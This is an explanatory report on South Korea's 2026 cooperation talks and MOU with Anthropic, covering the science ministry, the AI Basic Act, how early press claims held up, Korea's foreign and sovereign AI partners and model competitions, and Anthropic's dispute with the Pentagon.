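# South Korea's Cooperation Talks with Anthropic in 2026

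## The ministry, the company and the institutions involved

In February 2026, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, met Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, at an AI summit in India. In March, a ministry official said the two sides were in early talks but had decided nothing about a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a signed statement of what two parties intend to do together, according to a Korea Herald story relayed in LatestLY's *South Korea in early talks with Anthropic on AI cooperation*. They signed an MOU on AI safety and cybersecurity in June, according to Digital Today's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security* (2026).

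### The ministry and its minister

The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communication technology) controls about a third of the government's research budget and leads on AI policy. *韓国李政権の科学技術政策* (2026), a Japan Science and Technology Agency survey of the new government's science policy, describes how the ministry's standing rose after President Lee Jae-myung took office in June 2025. Lee made the science minister a deputy prime minister, reviving a post that had lapsed for 17 years. The ministry's AI bureau became a full policy office, and the minister now chairs a standing meeting of ministers on science and AI. The ministry's 2026 budget is 23.8 trillion won (roughly $16 billion), including 5.1 trillion won for AI infrastructure, skills and adoption.

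The ministry still shares authority over AI with other bodies. The National AI Strategy Committee, chaired by the president, decides major AI policy and coordinates the departments, whereas its predecessor mostly gave advice. The National Intelligence Service has its own responsibility for AI security in the public sector. A foreign company that signs with the ministry therefore has valuable support from the strongest single department, but no commitment from the intelligence service or the president's office.

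Bae came to the job from industry. A profile that Austria's science ministry took from the Korean ministry's website (BMBWF, 2026) lists a doctorate in computer vision from Kwangwoon University, followed by posts at Samsung Thales from 2006, SK Telecom from 2011 and the LG group from 2016. In 2021 Bae became president of LG AI Research, which develops LG's Exaone language models. Few ministers have that kind of experience to draw on when questioning an AI developer about its models, and Bae had also spent years building Korean alternatives to the product Anthropic sells.

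The government's stated goal is to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, which in practice means third, behind the United States and China. Its plan for doing so is 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI action plan for 2026 to 2028, which the committee and the ministry issued in February 2026. It contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, each with a responsible department and a deadline. The ministry is responsible for 121 of the recommendations, the most of any department, followed by the education ministry with 32. Of the 326 recommendations, 266 are due before the end of 2026. One of the ministry's assignments is to acquire at least 50,000 advanced AI chips by the end of 2028, two years ahead of the earlier target.

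At least one of the plan's recommendations has already become law. The plan recommended requiring that training data from government-funded projects go into AI Hub, a public data platform. 이 (2026) reports in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* that an amendment to the AI Basic Act, the country's general AI law, created this requirement in October 2026.

The plan assigns the ministry to build a Korean language model for cyber defence, so that the country does not depend on the general models of large foreign companies and sensitive data about threats stays in South Korea. This is a form of sovereign AI, meaning models a country builds and runs for itself. Cybersecurity is also one of the two fields in which the ministry later signed with Anthropic.

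### Anthropic and Claude

Anthropic is an AI developer based in San Francisco. Amodei, a physicist by training who had led research at OpenAI, founded it in 2021 with several former OpenAI colleagues. Its family of AI models, Claude, can answer questions, write software and work as agents that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. The company sells access to Claude and researches AI safety, both of which matter to South Korea.

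Anthropic already had a substantial Korean business when the MOU was signed. When it announced its Seoul office in June, Anthropic (2026) ranked South Korea among the top dozen countries for use of Claude.ai. Naver, the country's leading internet company, had given Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to its entire engineering organisation. LG CNS, the IT arm of Bae's former employer, was rolling Claude out to thousands of staff, with the rest of the LG group to follow. Anthropic chose these examples for an announcement meant to attract more customers, but they show that it had commercial reasons, apart from any interest in safety, to want good relations with the ministry that regulates AI in Korea.

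### The Korea AI Safety Institute and KISA

The Korea AI Safety Institute is one of two public bodies that do the technical work on the Korean side. It tests AI models for dangerous or unreliable behaviour and develops the testing methods. It opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory under the ministry, and Article 12 of the AI Basic Act now gives it a legal basis. Under the June MOU, it is to evaluate the safety of Anthropic's models in Korean. MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026) describes an agreement the institute made the same month with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to share evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk uses of AI.

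The Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* (2026) translates the Korean institute's name as "Artificial Intelligence Security Institute", which is almost the same name as that of the British body with the same initials. Readers of English-language coverage therefore have to check which country's institute is meant.

The Korea Internet and Security Agency (KISA) handles cyber incidents in the private sector, collects reports of software flaws and runs a certification scheme for corporate security. It too reports to the ministry. The action plan acknowledges that hackers have broken into companies that held security certificates, and that victims report only some attacks, largely because they fear reputational damage and fines of up to 100 billion won. The plan would shift the focus from paper certification towards finding flaws early. It would give legal protection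 to ethical hackers who look for flaws and establish an agreed procedure for reporting, fixing and publishing them.

When the ministry met Anthropic in May 2026, officials from KISA and the Korea AI Safety Institute joined the second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung. A main topic was Mythos, Anthropic's line of models with strong cybersecurity abilities. KISA attended because it wants software flaws repaired. A model that finds them quickly is useful to the agency, but alarming if KISA learns of the flaws no sooner than everyone else.

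The ministry negotiates with Anthropic and wants the partnership to succeed, but it also oversees the Korea AI Safety Institute, which will test Anthropic's models. Nothing suggests that the institute has softened a result for that reason. Still, unless the institute publishes its methods and results, outside readers have less reason to trust a favourable finding from it than from an independent tester.

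### The AI Basic Act

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Yoo (2026), South Korea was second only to the European Union in adopting a general AI law. Much of the Act is industrial policy. Articles 13 to 25 cover matters such as start-ups, training data and data centres, while the main duties for companies are in Articles 31 to 36, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English list of the articles (KLRI, 2025).

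Article 32 matters most to developers of powerful models. It applies above a threshold of computing power, which the ministry set at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) over the model's training. A developer above the threshold must find, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and keep a system for managing them. Computing power alone may not bring a model under the rule. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, also lists state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights among the criteria. In January 2026, Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* predicted that the rule would reach only a very limited set of advanced models. Anthropic does not publish its training figures, so outsiders cannot be certain which versions of Claude exceed the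 threshold, though the strongest ones probably do.

Other duties depend on what a system does, whatever its size. The Act defines "high-impact" AI as systems that can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes medical devices, nuclear facilities, hiring, loan assessment and the marking of schoolchildren among these areas. Operators of such systems need a risk management plan, human oversight and a way to explain results, among other things. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that both sets of duties can apply to the same system. Anyone who offers generative AI, including Anthropic, must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and must label certain outputs.

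Foreign companies face one further requirement. A company with no address or office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it passes any one of these marks:

- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year

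A company may also have to appoint a local representative if it has been fined for defying a ministry order. The rule gives Korean officials someone in the country to deal with. Anthropic's Seoul office presumably meets that need already, since the requirement covers only firms without a local presence.

Ordinary enforcement had not begun by early December 2026. The ministry had promised a grace period of at least a year, with no investigations or fines except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. On 8 December the Korea Enterprises Federation, the main employers' lobby, asked the government to extend the period beyond its January 2027 end, arguing that officials had still not settled the detailed standards. 김 (2026) reported in the Electronic Times article *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* that a decision was still awaited. The article also cites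 a January survey of 101 start-ups, only 2% of which were drawing up a plan to comply.

The employers have an interest in delay, but other evidence supports their complaint about unclear standards. By late September the ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries, according to 조 (2026) in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Of these, 212 were about transparency and labelling, and 117 were about what counts as high-impact AI. In November the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave an example of the problem, which 김 (2026) reported for ZDNet Korea in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. A bank that builds its own AI to assess loans could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, and so owes them no notice. Kang did not endorse that argument, but offered it to show that the wording leaves room for it in a field the Act expressly names.

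The ministry is revising its guideline on high-impact AI. 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026) gives a target of January 2027, or mid-2027 at the latest, so fines could become possible before the standards are clarified.

The AI Basic Act's maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000, hardly matters to a company of Anthropic's size. The Act constrains large foreign developers mainly because the ministry can investigate and issue orders, and because it would be embarrassing to defy a government whose companies are good customers. The Act's general duty to manage risk does not give Korean defenders advance notice of particular software flaws, so the ministry had to request it from Anthropic at a meeting in May. Digital Today's *Govt asks Anthropic to share info ahead of vulnerability disclosure* (2026) reports that the meeting covered both this request and cooperation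 on the Act.

### What a memorandum of understanding is

Governments and companies use an MOU to record a shared intention without binding themselves to it. If one party does nothing, the other can protest or withdraw, but it normally cannot ask a court for damages or an order to perform.

A court will enforce a contract because the parties meant to bind themselves. Judges look at the wording rather than the title to decide whether a document is a contract or a memorandum of understanding (MOU). Firm promises, payments and a clause naming the court for disputes suggest a contract, while phrases such as "intend to" and "will endeavour to" suggest an MOU. Mixed documents are common, and an otherwise non-binding MOU may contain a binding confidentiality clause.

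A treaty is an agreement under international law between states or international organisations, so a company such as Anthropic cannot conclude one with South Korea. Whether a document between governments is a treaty can be less clear. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia were a binding international agreement, although Bahrain's minister denied having intended one. In March 2026 Bae signed a science and technology agreement with another government, which is set out in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry. It has the same title as the document with Anthropic.

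An MOU that neither side can enforce still has modest benefits. It names the people who are supposed to talk to each other, gives their staff a reason to spend time on the work, and creates a public expectation that makes it awkward to drop the subject quietly. But MOUs are easy to sign. In September and October 2025 alone, the South Korean government signed MOUs with the investment company BlackRock on data centres and with OpenAI on data centres, training and start-ups, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency. A signature is therefore weaker evidence that anything will follow than named tasks, dates and budgets.

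Any obligations Anthropic has under the AI Basic Act do not depend on the MOU. They applied before June 2026 and would still apply if the company withdrew from it.

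## What was said in March 2026, and how to read it

### The meeting in New Delhi

Before Bae met Amodei, another part of the Korean government was already talking to Anthropic. In October 2025, Anthropic announced plans to open a Seoul office in early 2026 and said its leaders would visit the city the following week (Anthropic, 2025). Lim Munyoung, standing vice chairman of the National AI Strategy Committee, met Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann in early November, three months before the summit. They discussed Anthropic's approach to safety, its plans to enter the Korean market and possible cooperation, according to The Asia Business Daily.

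The India AI Impact Summit was the fourth in a series of top-level AI meetings, after those in Britain, South Korea and France. The Korea Times (2026) reported beforehand that it would run from 16 to 20 February, with Bae leading the Korean delegation. IANS's *Science minister shares S. Korea's AI vision at India Impact Summit* (2026), which draws on the Korean news agency Yonhap, describes a two-day event that began on Thursday 19 February. IANS probably counted only the high-level sessions. The ministry announced on 19 February that the meeting with Amodei had taken place, so it happened that day or slightly earlier. Neither IANS nor the Seoul press gave the exact day.

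Accounts of the conversation differ mainly in how specific they are. In the IANS report, the ministry says only that Bae and Amodei discussed cooperation in the AI industry. The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyunghun Holds Bilateral Meeting with Anthropic CEO* (2026), citing the same day's announcement, reports that they discussed cooperation on AI safety and the likely effect on industry of Claude Cowork, an AI agent that Anthropic had released in January. Neither article mentions an MOU. Bae seems to have publicised the meeting as well, since Digital Today later ran a photograph of the pair, presumably taken in New Delhi, and credited it to his social media.

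### Three Korean stories and their retellings

By 16 March three Korean news organisations had reported on what might come of the meeting. Yonhap listed policy cooperation, the use of AI in public services and work on AI safety as possibilities. The Chosun Daily, citing government and industry sources, reported that the ministry was considering formal steps, including an MOU. It added that officials were looking at joint safety research through the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and that Bae and Amodei had discussed the planned Seoul office.

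The Korea Herald quoted an unnamed ministry official, who confirmed the February meeting and said that Bae and Amodei had discussed AI technology and industry trends, and whether they might work together later. But the official said that "nothing has been decided" on an MOU "or any specific form of cooperation".

Many readers outside South Korea read these stories second-hand. The Indian news agency ANI rewrote the Korea Herald's article, and The Tribune and other Indian outlets carried the result. *South Korea Expands AI Partnerships as Government Explores Cooperation With Anthropic* (2026), from Fintech News Hong Kong, repeats the Chosun Daily's claims. Such rewriting tends to blur who said what. ANI, for instance, opens by reporting that Seoul held early talks as it looked to broaden its ties beyond OpenAI, "according to the Ministry of Science and ICT". The ministry may only have confirmed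 the talks, and a journalist may well have added the motive, since the official's quoted words do not mention OpenAI. ANI also passes on Yonhap's list of subjects without saying who gave it to Yonhap.

Some outlets left out the official's caution. Digital Watch's *Seoul deepens ties with global AI developers* reported that officials "are working toward a memorandum of understanding", but omitted the statement that they had decided nothing. The Chosun Daily's sources had said the ministry was considering an MOU, which is a weaker claim because a ministry can consider an agreement without working toward it.

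Republic World's *South Korea Looks Beyond OpenAI, Begins Talks With Anthropic* (2026) printed the full ANI text, including the official's denial, under a headline announcing the start of talks. The only meeting the article describes had taken place a month earlier. The last paragraph ends with the stray words "suggest a good headline for this", which look like an instruction to a chatbot pasted in with the article. If so, the headline is a chatbot's summary of a rewritten story, and the word "Begins" is no evidence of what happened in Seoul.

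Digital Watch turned out to be right in that the ministry signed an MOU three months later. But nothing in its March article supports the stronger wording, so a reader who planned around an imminent agreement would have been relying on luck.

### How to read an early announcement

A more careful reader would first consider who was speaking. The Korea Herald's official and the Chosun Daily's sources were all anonymous, but the official was more accountable because the ministry would have had to answer for a false statement made on its behalf. The Chosun Daily's "government and industry sources" could include people from other departments, from Anthropic or from a Korean company hoping to sell Claude. They may know more than an official spokesperson will admit, but they may also want the deal to happen and hope that a news story will help.

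The official denied that a decision had been made, but did not deny considering an MOU, wanting one or exchanging drafts of one, so the official and the Chosun Daily's sources could all have been telling the truth. The ministry likewise declined to confirm any specific framework for cooperation, which is different from saying that Yonhap had the subjects wrong. It left open who had first suggested an MOU, whether a draft existed and when the two sides would next meet.

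It helps to record, when each claim is made, what later event would confirm it. For an MOU, that event is a signature. For AI in public services, it might be a named agency starting to use Claude under the agreement, and for research with the British institute, a joint project or publication. "Policy cooperation" is too vague to be of much use to someone planning a negotiation, because almost any later meeting between a ministry and a company would confirm it.

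The table sorts the main March claims by who stood behind them, and sets each against what had happened by the end of June.

| Claim in March | Who stood behind it | Position by the end of June |
|---|---|---|
| Bae and Amodei met and discussed possible cooperation | The ministry | Public since 19 February |
| No decision on an MOU | The ministry | Overtaken when the two sides signed one in June |
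| The ministry was considering an MOU | Unnamed government and industry sources, in the Chosun Daily | Borne out |
| Work on AI safety was possible | Yonhap, source not given; the ministry had named the subject in February | Borne out: the MOU covers it |
| AI in public services was possible | Yonhap, source not given | Unclear: Anthropic mentioned the public sector, the ministry's summary did not |
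| Policy cooperation was possible | Yonhap, source not given | Too vague to test, though the May meeting covered the AI Basic Act |
| Officials were looking at joint research through the British and Korean institutes | The Chosun Daily | Not borne out: the June accounts mention only the Korean institute |
| The Seoul office was waiting for a country manager | Reporters' background | Borne out: Anthropic named one in May and opened the office in June |
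| Seoul was widening its partnerships beyond OpenAI | Probably reporters' interpretation | Borne out: the government counted four partner companies by June |

The details that reporters added themselves are fairly reliable. The Korea Herald's background on South Korea's rank in Claude use came from an index that Anthropic publishes, so anyone could check it. Its report that the office lacked a head was also sound, since Anthropic (2026) announced only on 26 May that KiYoung Choi, who came from the data company Snowflake, would run the Korean business. Sorting claims by origin therefore shows whom to ask about them, but it is a poor guide to whether they are true. A reporter's account of a government's motives deserves much more suspicion than background facts, which are often the safest part of a news story.

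Public services are the hardest case to score. Digital Today's summary of the ministry's June announcement covers safety and cybersecurity but not government offices' use of Claude. However, Digital Watch's *Anthropic and South Korea partner on AI safety and cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic described the MOU as supporting safe and responsible adoption of AI across the public sector. That could refer to a planned programme or to the kind of broad aim that companies put at the top of an announcement. Yonhap's claim gets at most partial credit until a public body adopts Claude because of the MOU.

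The biggest omission from these March stories is cybersecurity, which became one of the MOU's two fields. It is absent from Yonhap's list, from the Chosun Daily's claims as retold and from the official's remarks. The change was visible by 11 May, when the ministry held its roundtable with Anthropic. Digital Today reported that concern was by then growing about the threats that models such as Mythos could create, and that the two sides were looking for ways to cooperate on security. A reader in March could not have predicted this from the statements. Early lists of subjects describe what the parties have thought of so far, and a new AI model can change those lists within weeks.

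### Was the ministry early, or just guarded?

The official may have been cautious because the talks were at an early stage, or because they were further along and the ministry was protecting its bargaining position. Once a government announces that it wants an agreement, its minister is under pressure to sign one, so the company can wait and offer less.

Some evidence fits the bargaining explanation. People in government were apparently telling the Chosun Daily about a possible MOU while the ministry was playing it down. The official in March was also vaguer than the ministry had been in February, when it named AI safety and Claude Cowork as subjects. The official's terms, "AI technology" and "industry trends", could describe nearly any meeting with an AI company. Still, the official may have said more than the Korea Herald printed, or than ANI kept.

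Digital Today's June coverage is more suggestive. After mentioning the New Delhi meeting, it reported that the two sides had decided to pursue official cooperation on the occasion of the Seoul office opening, but it did not date that decision. If Bae and Amodei reached it in February, the official in March already knew that the ministry meant to do something formal, and "nothing has been decided" was true only in a rather narrow sense. But they could equally have decided in April or May. Even a February decision would have been little more than a plan to sign something on an unknown date at an office that had no head.

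Australia was also negotiating with Anthropic in March 2026, which makes it a useful comparison. The Australian Government (2026) later released emails between its industry department and Anthropic from 10 to 12 March. In them, an official mentions a placeholder for 9:30 on Thursday morning, Canberra time, "to discuss the MOU", and suggests using part of the call to talk about model training. Someone at Anthropic agrees. The emails are convincing partly because they are routine messages scheduling a call about a named document, and nobody wrote them for the press. No comparable record from the Korean ministry appears to be public.

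The Australian Government (2026) published its MOU with Anthropic on 1 April, less than three weeks after that call. Presumably an Australian spokesperson could have truthfully told a journalist on 12 March that ministers had decided nothing. Officials can honestly say this whether there is no draft or one is nearly ready to sign, so the Korean official's statement does very little to show which of the two explanations is right.

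Later events are better evidence, and most of them favour the early-stage explanation. The next public step was the May roundtable, eight weeks later. The Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry said its purpose was to seek ways to cooperate in AI and cybersecurity, which would be an odd description if the terms had been largely settled since March. Cybersecurity had also become a main subject, which suggests that much of the content was still undecided. Anthropic also had few staff in Seoul. It had no country head until late May, and even at the June opening it had no policy officer there. Its headquarters and a policy officer in Tokyo supported its dealings with the Korean government.

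The bargaining explanation holds only if the ministry had something substantial to hide in March, and there is no direct evidence that it did. The ministry may still have held back somewhat for tactical reasons, since even a ministry with nothing settled has good reason not to look eager.

The ministry may also have been cautious for a reason unrelated to the terms. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the US government that spring, after the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. An official in Seoul might reasonably have hesitated to publicize a partnership with a company that South Korea's main ally was fighting in court. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a possible improvement in relations on 17 April, when Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The ministry's next public meeting with Anthropic came after that date, which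 is consistent with this explanation, but no Korean official is known to have given this reason.

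## Deciding whether to seek an agreement, and with which company

In early 2026 the ministry could have kept OpenAI as its main foreign partner, added other foreign companies, or put its effort into Korean models. It chose a combination of these. The ministry published no comparison of the options, so outsiders have to infer its reasons from the agreements it signed and the money it committed.

### Staying with OpenAI

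OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had already signed an MOU with the ministry in October 2025. It covered developing the country's AI industry, bringing AI into the public sector and training skilled people. The government later set up a working-level task force to pursue follow-up projects, according to the ANI report in The Tribune.

No list of the task force's projects or results appears to be public. OpenAI also made agreements with Samsung and SK that October on memory chips and data centres, but these were deals between companies, so they are weak evidence of anything the task force did. The Korea AI Safety Institute's agreement with OpenAI in June 2026 covered safety evaluation, which was not one of the subjects agreed in October. The task force was at most five months old when the Anthropic talks became public, but the ministry still had little evidence that an MOU of this kind produces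 much.

The best argument for staying with OpenAI alone was its popularity. In a November 2026 talk, Eom Yeol, who heads the ministry's AI policy office, cited Mobile Index app-tracking figures showing that about 91% of Koreans who used an AI app in October had used ChatGPT. A ministry that wants AI in schools and local government offices might well get more from working with one company whose product people already know than from meeting several companies twice a year.

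But a government with one partner has no other company to compare it with. If OpenAI told the ministry that a fault in its Korean answers was hard to fix, officials would learn a lot by asking a competitor the same question. The October agreement with OpenAI also covered only subjects related to growth, so a ministry that wanted to test models for dangerous behaviour, or to hear early about software flaws, needed either a new agreement with OpenAI or another partner.

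### Adding other foreign companies

By 18 June 2026 the government had four foreign partners. In ZDNet Korea's report on the Anthropic MOU, 김 described Nvidia as the partner for infrastructure, OpenAI for frontier models (the most capable ones), Google DeepMind for research and Anthropic for safety. These roles overlap, since OpenAI also works on safety and Anthropic also sells frontier models.

Nvidia makes most of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that developers use to train large models. At the end of October 2025, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju, it announced plans to supply more than 260,000 of them to South Korea. About 50,000 were for the government, and most of the rest were for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. The ministry also signed an MOU with Nvidia and Hyundai on "physical AI", or AI that controls robots, vehicles and factories.

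The Google DeepMind arrangement is harder to date. It existed by 18 June but may not have existed in March, when The Tribune described OpenAI as Seoul's most visible foreign AI partner and mentioned Google only as a company expanding its sales to businesses.

The ministry kept adding partners after Anthropic. On 23 July Bae signed an MOU with AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, as Nam (2026) reported in *AMD, science ministry team up to set up AI R&D center*. AMD agreed to prepare a research centre in South Korea and to work on systems that combine its processors with Korean-designed AI chips. As the market leader, Nvidia has less reason to help Korean chips into its customers' data centres, so adding AMD as a second supplier gave the ministry help that Nvidia probably would not have offered.

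That is the general case for having several partners, and signing an MOU with each takes little work. Using an MOU takes more, because officials have to prepare the meetings, read the test results and follow up when the company stops responding. The same few officials would do this for every partner.

A more serious weakness is that all five companies are American or, in the case of London-based Google DeepMind, American-owned. Having five partners protects the ministry against trouble at one supplier, but offers much less protection against a decision by the US government. The export-control directive of June 2026 covered only Anthropic's models, but a wider order could have cut off OpenAI's and Google's at the same time.

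### Building Korean models

The main Korean alternative is a state-run competition to build a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular jobs. The government launched the competition in June 2025 and set a target of reaching at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam's *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026).

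The ministry chose five teams, each led by one company, and has been eliminating them in stages. In January 2026 it dropped those led by Naver Cloud and NC AI, then admitted a start-up, Motif Technologies, to fill a vacancy. On 18 August it dropped Motif. That left LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage, as Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*. The ministry plans to choose two finalists in February 2027.

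The state supports the teams mostly with computing power. Each surviving team receives about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs for the second half of 2026, up from about 768 in the first half. Officials valued this at roughly 40 billion won (under $30 million) per team, based on six months' rent (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). The national AI action plan also calls for the health ministry to open medical data to the project and for the science ministry to draft a law that would let such models train on copyrighted works.

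The August evaluation was worth 100 points. Benchmarks, or standardised tests of a model's abilities, counted for 40. Of these, 25 came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international measure that combines nine tests in areas such as coding and scientific reasoning, and 15 from a Korean public agency's tests, which included Korean language and safety. A panel of ten outside experts could award up to 35 points. Users, made up of 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public, could award the other 25, as 서 (2026) reported in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*.

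The table gives the full marks from *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) alongside each model's raw score on the August edition of the international index.

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total (100) | Raw index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 | 35 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 | 37 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 | 31 |
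| Motif (eliminated) | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 | 47 |

Motif's model scored highest on the international index, but the company came last. Its raw score of 47 earned only 11.9 of 25 points, and at that rate even the leading American model would earn about 16. The index could therefore separate the teams by only a few points, and Motif lost more than that with users. Its result is still remarkable given that, by the company's own account in 서 (2026), *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입"*, about 30 developers built the model in five months with about 700 GPUs supplied by the state. The model has 314 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. SK Telecom's lower-scoring model has 688 billion, according to 안 and 서 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*.

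The result looked awkward for the ministry because Bae used to run LG AI Research, whose model scored lowest on the index and highest with the expert panel. There is no sign that Bae influenced the panel, and the randomly chosen members of the public also liked LG's model best. But the ministry would have done better to publish the full marks at once. It at first named only the teams that advanced, and released the marks nine days later, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed.

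Specialists disagreed about what the competition should measure. In 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, Choi Byung-ho of Korea University argued that a sovereign model has to suit Korean industry, language, culture and security needs, which global benchmarks do not test well. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University also wanted to limit the weight of foreign rankings, but objected to replacing them with impressions and proposed measuring usability through factors such as response time and running cost. That seems right, because a hospital choosing a model needs those figures more than a popularity score.

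By November South Korea was still far behind the leaders. Eom gave the best index scores as 63 for the United States, 60 for China and 47 for South Korea. The Korean score is about 75% of the American one, and the 95% target would require about 60 on this index. It matches the score of Motif's model, so the country's best result apparently still came from a team that the ministry had eliminated.

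The government has responded with a second, larger programme, under which it plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in a frontier model from March 2027. Participating companies must match the sum. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) breaks the government's money down into 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer GPUs and 800 billion won for training data. More than four-fifths of the state's investment in AI independence would therefore go on American-designed chips. According to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026), the ministry planned to invite applications once the National Assembly passed the 2027 budget and to choose recipients around February.

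Ryu, the second vice minister, called it unrealistic to aim for parity with the richest American companies and set the best Chinese open models as the goal (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). Ryu had not decided whether the two finalists of the older competition would get the same kind of support as before. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) describes continuing doubt about how the two programmes will divide the work.

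### Why defence and health care favour Korean models

According to The Tribune, the government backs Korean models for defence and health care because data security, regulatory control and national strategy matter more in those fields. The article does not describe a ban on foreign models.

The action plan warns that relying on one country's or one company's models in public services puts security, the economy and control over data at risk. It calls for a competitive Korean model by the end of 2027, which would then become the standard choice for national AI projects. The health ministry is to build a medical model on top of it. The plan argues that health care reflects each country's institutions and culture, and the medical model is meant to help supply emergency and specialist care in regions that lack it.

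Defence use is harder still, because a foreign supplier can monitor or interrupt a service that runs on its own computers, and can also forbid certain uses. An army that depends on a foreign model is subject to the rules of both the supplier and its government.

These are good reasons to have Korean models, but weaker reasons to use only Korean models. In a Facebook post on 30 September, Bae acknowledged that many Korean workplaces were using Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the ministry had turned away from American companies in early 2026, some organisations would probably have chosen Chinese models over Korean ones. The ministry would also have had no Korean substitute for the foreign models that were strongest in cybersecurity. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (Park, 2026) links this gap to fears about access.

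### What Anthropic stood to gain

Anthropic wanted customers in South Korea, and in February 2026 it began hiring in Seoul for a planned office that would concentrate on sales to businesses. South Korea ranked seventh of 116 countries for Claude use in the January 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, which suggested that demand was strong.

The ranking adjusts for population so that large countries do not lead it simply because they are large. Anthropic divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population (people aged 15 to 64). A country with 3% of the use and 1% of the working-age population scores 3, and a score of 1 means that use is in proportion to that population.

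The ranking does not show how many Koreans use Claude, because a few thousand programmers who work with it all day can raise the score as much as a much larger number of occasional users. It covers only Claude, so it cannot be used to compare Claude with ChatGPT. The country figures come from Claude's consumer service, so they exclude companies that build Claude into their own software.

According to Mobile Index, Claude's phone app had about 140,000 monthly users in South Korea in October 2025, shortly before the ranking appeared, and was seventh among AI apps. A year later it had 2.1 million and was second. These figures exclude people who use Claude only on a computer, as many programmers do, but they suggest that when Bae met Amodei, Claude had a small and unusually active Korean following and Anthropic had much room to grow.

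Some Korean companies also stood to gain from Anthropic's success. SK Telecom announced a $100 million investment in the company in August 2023, along with plans to develop a language model for telecoms firms. It is also one of the three teams left in the national competition, with state support to build an alternative to Claude. Backing both is a sensible hedge for SK Telecom, but a ministry taking its advice on foreign partners should keep both interests in mind.

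An agreement with a respected government would also have helped Anthropic's reputation, which mattered more than usual in March 2026 because its own government was calling it a security risk.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

This risk was apparent from news coverage in Seoul. On 18 March, the Korean business daily Financial News noted in *Anthropic hires weapons experts to "block AI-powered lethal weapons"* (2026) that Anthropic had clashed with the US Department of Defense over large-scale surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision.

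Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons by themselves, and that AI made it far too easy to assemble scattered personal data into a picture of someone's life. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, arguing that the government should decide how to use military technology within the law and that a supplier should have no veto. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

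The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) says the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

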